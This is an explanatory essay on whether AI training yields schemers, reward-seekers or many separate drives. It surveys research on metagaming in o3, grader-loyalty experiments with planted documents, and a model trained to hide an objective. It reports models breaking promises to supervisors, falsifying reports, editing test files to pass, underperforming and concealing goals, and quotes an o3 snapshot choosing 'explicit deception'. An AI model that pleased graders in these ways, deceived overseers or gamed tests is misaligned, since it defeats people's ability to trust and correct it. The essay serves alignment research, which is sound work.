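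Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies to every task could take up fewer of the network's weights than a long list of separate drives. This doesn't count against the intended motivation, since "help the user" is also a single goal. A simple goal can also require complicated knowledge. An agent that wants only reward must work out what each grader rewards, while an agent with a habit of writing tidy comments doesn't need to know why they score well.

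In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) add that "simple" has no agreed meaning here. If a simple goal is one with a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then "simpler goals are more likely" is true by definition and doesn't help us identify which goals those are.

Selection for speed, by contrast, favors kludges over fitness-seekers and fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer has to work out that good scores lead to deployment and that deployment serves its plan, whereas a fitness-seeker can skip that reasoning and a kludge can skip even more. However, an agent could reason this through once, settle on "do well in training", and then rely on the same quick habits as a kludge.

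In a related argument, Redwood Research suggests that training could turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker. If doing well in training is always the schemer's best strategy, it never uses the reasoning that would lead it to stop trying to do well, and that unused reasoning could erode. But the same could happen to an agent that wants deployment, because it never has to choose between deployment and reward during training. The argument also assumes that training removes unused reasoning, which may happen slowly or not at all.

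### Counting possible goals

Another argument for expecting scheming is that many different goals could lead to it. Almost any long-term goal, from making paperclips to curing diseases, gives an agent a reason to do well in training, while few goals are about reward itself. The researcher Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2023 report that scheming deserves serious weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

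Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

Nearly all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add. Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these classifiers were close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data.

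In the discussion below the essay, several readers defended a corrected version of the argument. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings instead of functions predicts that networks will generalise, so the addition example doesn't refute it. For goals, the corrected version amounts to

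$$P(\text{family}) \propto \sum_{g \,\in\, \text{family}} p(g)\,f(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is how readily the network learns goal $g$, and $f(g)$ is how strongly training favours it. Suppose training favours all the goals equally, and wanting reward has a $p$ of 0.5. If there are 1,000 scheming goals with a $p$ of 0.001 each, they total 1.0 and scheming is twice as likely. If each has a $p$ of 0.0001, they total 0.1 and scheming is five times less likely.

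The number of goals is therefore not enough to predict which ones training will produce. That also requires knowing what networks readily learn, and nobody has measured $p$ for goals like these. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes this condition in its general form of the argument, which holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

The CoinRun experiments are somewhat reassuring. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to seek it, even though many stranger goals would also have fitted those levels. But that agent was far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer would collect the coin in every training level whatever it ultimately wanted, so more varied levels wouldn't expose it.

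Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate part of the system that could have any content. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals to choose from, the program would pick odd plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating, rather than plot to abolish lawsuits. An objective inside a system can therefore be a poor guide to what the system does. The example is less informative about an agent that can reason about why a plan would work, since it might reject the endless cleaning.

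"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" puts the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That is too confident. The paper's criticism of counting arguments removes a reason to expect scheming, but such a low estimate needs positive evidence that networks don't readily learn to scheme. The paper's evidence for this is indirect, such as the tendency of networks to prefer functions that change little when the input changes.

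### When developers do the selecting

Before release, developers also test their models, change the training and test again. This adds a second round of selection, which can favour different motivations from the first. One method is an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something undesirable. A model that wants only reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A schemer, or a fitness-seeker that wants deployment, has a reason to refuse.

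Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 have the intended motivation, 30 want reward, and 10 are schemers. The tests reject 5% of the intended models, 90% of the reward-seekers and 20% of the schemers, which leaves 57 intended models, 3 reward-seekers and 8 schemers. The tests have raised the share of intended models from 60% to 84%, but they have also raised the share of schemers from 10% to 12% of all models, and from 25% to 73% of the unintended ones.

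Redwood Research worries that competition will make this worse. A company that keeps finding misalignment can release the model anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. Training against the warning signs may only teach the model to distrust the tests. But a schemer has to recognise which situations are tests, and it will get caught if it often guesses wrong. A model may also refuse the developers' offer because it doesn't believe it, rather than because it is scheming.

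Some philosophers doubt that selection is a good guide to AI motives. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems meets the basic conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones. He expected this to produce selfish systems that seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions and can produce docile animals. AI developers also choose features with some foresight, copy ideas from unrelated systems and redesign whole systems at once, which makes the process less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that escape human control and reproduce on their own.

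Their criticism concerns competition between AI systems, while Mallen and Shlegeris discuss how an automatic score selects motivations inside one network. Still, the comparison with breeding is a useful reminder that people choose the score and can change it. It also suggests a risk, because a breeder who judges dogs only when they know someone is watching may end up with dogs that behave well only then.

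Mallen and Shlegeris note two limits of their analysis. An agent that is caught using an exploit early may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward, so the result can depend on the order of events as well as on the rewards. Their graph also leaves out the possibility that a capable system will think about its own motives and revise them.

### Many rewards, many drives?

An agent trained on three reward signals won't necessarily develop three drives. Training adds the signals together before the update, and the total doesn't show how much each one contributed. A single drive to write good code could satisfy both the tests and the reward model. One signal can also produce several drives, as when a simulated mouse trained to solve mazes learned to seek both the cheese and the top right corner.

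A more important factor is how often training presents situations that the agent handles badly with its existing drives. If developers grade the agent with only a test program and one fixed reward model, it can earn the maximum reward with one drive to pass the tests and another to satisfy the reward model. An agent with a general motivation, such as wanting reward, would earn no more. But when a new kind of grader appears, an agent with only those two drives may choose badly even if it knows what would score well. Training then strengthens any motivation that leads the agent to use this knowledge.

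Suppose the two drives and the general motivation earn the same reward under familiar graders, but under an unfamiliar one the drives earn 1.2 and the general motivation earns 1.7. Suppose also that thinking about the grader costs 0.02 points per task, because it makes answers longer. If a share $q$ of tasks has an unfamiliar grader, the general motivation earns more when

$$0.5\,q > 0.02$$

which means that more than 4% of tasks must have unfamiliar graders. A grader also stops being unfamiliar once the agent has learned a drive for it. A fixed set of graders will therefore favour the general motivation only for a while, unless the set is too large for the agent to learn a drive for each. Constant novelty keeps the advantage going, and rubrics written separately for each prompt could provide it.

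Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. Each passage trains a model to repeat that passage and to use patterns that help with many others. Training strengthens the general patterns more because they apply more often. One reader of their essay pointed out that language models also memorise passages word for word, and that larger models seem to memorise more. A model could likewise have both general and specific motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experimental Anthropic model that sought to exploit its reward when coding but behaved well in chat.

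The general motivation needn't be a desire for reward. Wanting to do what the user needs will earn as much reward if the graders for new tasks are accurate, but less if they often make mistakes.

### Shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory is the best-known argument that training produces many drives. Turner had argued that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Shard theory proposes that training instead forms shards, which are parts of a network that influence behaviour in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts become a lasting influence on decisions that involve friends.

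According to LessWrong's reference page *Shard Theory*, the theory covers both brains and artificial networks. It holds that reinforcement makes a shard more likely to become active again in similar situations. The coding agent could have one shard that responds to failing tests, another to messy code, and a third to a frustrated user. When several shards are active, the agent's action depends on their relative strength.

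Shard theory's picture of an agent resembles a kludge, but shard theory is about how drives form one reward at a time, whereas Mallen and Shlegeris ask which final set of drives would earn the most reward. An agent could therefore keep a shard that formed early and no longer earns much reward, because later training rarely corrected it. The maze experiments fit this picture well, though a small network trained on one game is weak evidence about a large language model.

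### From many values to one

Richard Ngo accepts that AI systems may begin with many separate values but doubts that they will keep them. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts out caring about honesty, fairness and kindness may decide that all three matter because they increase welfare, and then begin to lie whenever a lie would do more good.

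Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means keeping the values one already has. The result could be good or bad:

| Early values | Possible broader value |
|---|---|
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what people would ideally have wanted |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Curiosity and stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |

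Training can also narrow an agent's goals. An agent that values resources in general may end up valuing just money if money is the only resource in its training tasks. Ngo thinks this narrowing could work against scheming, since an agent might lose a hidden goal that almost never affects its actions.

Ngo also doubts that an agent would keep wanting reward. Once training stops, it's unclear what would count as reward, so he expects that an agent, as it reflects further, would move towards goals that make sense in every situation. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has suggested that an agent could instead care about the reward it would get if the current task were part of training. Ngo replies that this is also poorly defined in many cases, for example when developers train several versions of a model on different tasks.

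One reader objected that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to replace them with a broader value W. The agent might use W as a shortcut, the reader argued, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that when separate values conflict, they often don't determine what to do. Suppose a coding agent values both passing tests and obeying its user, and the user asks it to delete a failing test. The two values alone don't settle what it should do, but a broader value could.

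This answers part of the objection. Conflicts give an agent a reason to find some way of deciding, but it could learn which value takes priority in each kind of case, as people often do. Ngo says that his account is speculative and that AI systems may systematise their values much less than people do.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

If language models had one general goal, or had merged their values into one, their choices should be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 models and 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and switched the order of the options to reduce bias. They then fitted a utility model, in which each outcome $x$ has an average value $m_x$ and a variance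 $v_x$ that measures how much its value fluctuates:

$$P(\text{the model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest models had cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they gave the answer with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely didn't intend.

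Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that each model has a single ranking of its preferences. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, which no single ranking can explain. Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model switches between several rankings, each consistent by itself. In the car dilemmas, they estimate the equivalent of two to five equally common rankings for six of the models, and one for the seventh.

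Their main statistical test is stricter than looking for cycles. If a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C. Any single ranking with equal noise for every item meets this condition, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the noise to vary between items. If A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5, their formula gives an 84% preference for A over B but only 69% for A over C. A single ranking can therefore fail the test, although it can't produce a true cycle like the one in the athlete example.

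The extra rankings also may not reflect values. Chawla and colleagues estimate nearly five rankings for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, a question with correct answers. The rankings there more plausibly reflect different ways of guessing than different values.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more important doubt, which is whether these preferences motivate anything. They also found consistent choices in seven models, with fitted utilities that correctly predicted 94.4% of new ones. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake:

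| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. They may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, or they may already have been writing as well as they could without further instructions. The effect of harmful outcomes suggests that models don't ignore consequences altogether, though it could also reflect training to avoid helping with harm. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on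 how well they performed tasks.

A preference that appears only in a model's answers to questions isn't yet a motivation. Even real preferences may not come from reinforcement learning. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of models from different developers become more similar as the models get larger, and suspect that shared pretraining text is the cause. If so, a coherent set of preferences is little evidence about whether training on many rewards produces one goal or many.

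## Testing whether a model works for its grader

A general wish to satisfy the grader is hard to detect because it usually leads to the same behaviour as a wish to help. Suppose the coding agent's developers want thorough repairs, and its grader rewards them. An agent that serves its developers and one that serves its grader will both hand in thorough repairs, so testers can't distinguish them by examining more of these repairs. The agents behave differently only when they believe the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

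Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late training snapshot of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data after the request described a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. This is only weak evidence that the model was working for the grader, because the researchers chose the example as an illustration and the model may have mistaken the block for an instruction.

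### Why varied training may not help

In CoinRun, developers can discourage an agent from simply running to the right by moving the coin, because running right then earns less. This may not work against grader-pleasing, because a grader also scores every new situation they add. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 training tasks contain a faulty test, an agent that only wants to pass tests loses reward by not reporting the faulty ones. An agent that wants to please its grader reports them because it expects a reward, and averages 1.00, the same as the intended agent. If the grader wrongly penalised those reports, the intended agent would drop to 0.99 and the grader-pleaser would stay at 1.00.

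Training penalises a grader-pleaser that guesses wrong about what the grader wants, but this may only teach it to guess better. Similarly, when training meant to correct misconduct penalises a model for lying, the model might learn that graders check for lies in that kind of task, and keep lying wherever it expects no check. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from their earlier work, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers could catch a careless grader-pleaser by adding graded tasks that look ungraded, but a careful one might conclude that almost anything could be a graded task.

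### What models write about their graders

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and some of those thoughts are about graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, traces such thoughts through part of o3's capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The term metagaming comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario.

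On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, although the training included no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning hardly changed in length. Some of the metagaming was hard to find, because o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was judging it.

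A model can think about its grader without obeying it. In a test where the model could mislead a safety board about its answers to a survey, reasoning about oversight became more common, but the rate of misconduct ended near where it started. The effect of later training, including alignment training, varied by test. Between the late snapshot and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the record-falsification test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

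The model may have improved on the record-falsification test because it became honest for the reasons its developers wanted, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Anthropic has evidence that a model can have such thoughts without writing them down. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training sessions for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a written thought, because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward.

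A model might also mention the grader as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. To find out whether a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, researchers have to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a method for testing whether a model works for its grader. They train the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, much as Jose and Stastny did to link cheating with a style of moral reasoning. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference, so the model has no examples of that behaviour to copy.

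Early attempts that changed one belief at a time failed. In one, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model given information about its grader's preferences could infer that users share them, and follow them for the users' sake.

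The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, such as comprehensions. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and the subscripts show what each supposedly prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead has a negative gap. A gap of zero can mean that neither party influences the model or that both influence it equally. The gap compares only these two influences, and a third, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, could matter more than either.

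The researchers used three coding-style choices that don't affect whether the code is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. They compared the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half for each party.

To combine results, they converted each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.4, while one from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36.

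### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the grader's version had a gap of 81 points against users on comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the method correctly detected the direction of the change. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for establishing whom a single model serves.

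A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Both had learned to edit the files containing their tests. These are the average gaps in the grader's favour on comprehensions, in percentage points:

| Model | Original version | Version trained to hack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and editing tests doesn't help a model choose between comprehensions and loops. The GPT-OSS model had apparently learned to give graders more weight in general. The smaller change in Kimi matches Redwood's impression that the model had learned less thoroughly from the training.

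### Four snapshots of o3

The researchers then applied the method to four snapshots from o3's capabilities training. For each snapshot, they trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten placed the coding task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

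On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest snapshots, whichever party opposed the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that it grew on each of the other four evaluations and overall:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Coding after a promise | >99.9% | 99.4% | >99.9% |
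| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17.1% | 88.6% | >99.9% |
| Longer programming exercises | 65.8% | 80.6% | 59.8% |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

The trend is strong overall, but in the ethical dilemmas the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Comparisons without the grader serve as a control, because a general increase in responsiveness to the documents could affect them too. Their gaps changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law still had a 98% probability of having increased. All these probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for differences between training runs, and the evidence comes from a single run of one model.

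### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In this test, an agent can finish its coding task only by using a restricted editing tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each snapshot had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

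| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times higher when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, while the early snapshot's were only about twice as high. A model that put the leadership first would have done the opposite, breaking its promise more often in the right-hand column. In one response, the late snapshot wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern, with a small difference for the early snapshot and a large one for the late snapshot.

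The late snapshot had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading the documents, so that rate doesn't mean the documents taught it to lie. The large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. Perhaps the snapshot had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both sets made the early snapshot break its promise much less often. That effect makes the individual rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two copies, because both read about honesty.

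### Other explanations for the gap

The gap may have grown only because the late snapshot recalled the documents more often while it worked. On the ten evaluations with moral conflicts, about 11% of its responses with the longest reasoning mentioned the preferences from the documents, compared with 1% of the early snapshot's. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the responses that recalled those preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each party. But on each of those ten evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early snapshot's responses, so the comparison rests on very little data.

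Another possibility is that the model found the claims about graders easier to believe. An automatic grader might check quotation marks, but it would be strange for a company's executives to care about them. When the researchers asked the early and late snapshots to rate how realistic the documents were, the ratings fell slightly for all the parties, which is weak evidence against this explanation. They haven't yet tried setting the grader against an authority closely associated with code, such as Python's official style guide. This objection applies less to the promise experiment, since it's easy to believe that executives want honesty.

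Training on the documents could also change behavior as well as beliefs. Before this training, the three versions of GPT-OSS with known loyalties sided with their chosen party in about 70% of test cases; afterwards, they did so in 37–46%. The GPT-OSS model that had learned to edit test files did so in 2% of runs after the training, no more often than the original model. But it still hacked tests in other ways, passing an impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original.

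The researchers also revised their documents and training method many times before the results became reliable. If the same method found no gap in a new model, developers couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to influence it.

### When the model spots the test

It would take far fewer resources to tell the model in its prompt what the grader and another party prefer, and then swap the two preferences. Højmark and colleagues tried this too. The method worked on models they had instructed to favour one party, and it showed both the early and late o3 snapshots leaning towards the grader. But the late snapshot didn't lean further than the early one, and in many comparisons it leaned less.

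One reason may be that an explicit conflict looks like a test. In one response, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. It was still trying to please a grader, but it would score as loyal to users. The late snapshot also responded less to prompt instructions in general, which would shrink its gap whatever its motives.

These are good reasons to distrust the prompt method. The researchers also count it against the method that it didn't show reward-seeking growing during training, as they expected, but this reason is weaker. The document method independently supports their expectation, but it is the method they are defending. Because the two methods disagree, there is some doubt about whether reward-seeking grew.

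Models could also recognise that the documents were invented. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one example, in which a model that had learned to hack wondered whether the information about grading was a "red herring". The search would miss any doubts the models didn't write down, and more capable models may be better at recognising a planted belief.

### Tastes a model had only read about

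An earlier experiment deliberately built a model that works for its grader. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on false claims that reward models have 52 biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and to answers that give the atomic number after any mention of a chemical element.

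Marks and colleagues trained the model to satisfy some of the reward models' preferences, and it also satisfied others that it had only read about. One preference they held back for testing was for colour words in answers written in Spanish. Learning only separate habits, such as adding chocolate, would not explain why the model started mentioning colours. It had apparently learned something closer to "do what reward models rate highly", and applied this to whatever it believed they rated highly.

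This shows that a language model can combine a motive it learned from training with facts it learned from reading. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a motive, because the researchers deliberately created this one. The o3 experiments are more informative about that, since o3's developers weren't trying to make it serve its grader.

Marks and colleagues also trained their model to hide its objective, then challenged teams of researchers to discover it. Not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues later searched an open copy of the model for words that the extra training had made more likely, even in unrelated text. These words, which included "chocolate" and "atomic", pointed to at least a third of the 52 tastes. This method can reveal what a model has learned about reward models, but not whether it acts on that knowledge.

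### Approval as an end or a means

None of these experiments shows why a model tries to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use approval to protect another goal. A fitness-seeker pursuing reward and a schemer trying to avoid retraining could both write comprehensions when they believe the grader prefers that style, and both could break the promise to the supervisor.

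If the grader lost its power over the model, a schemer would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader, while a model that valued approval for its own sake might continue. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change both what the model believes the grader rewards and what it believes about the consequences of its score.
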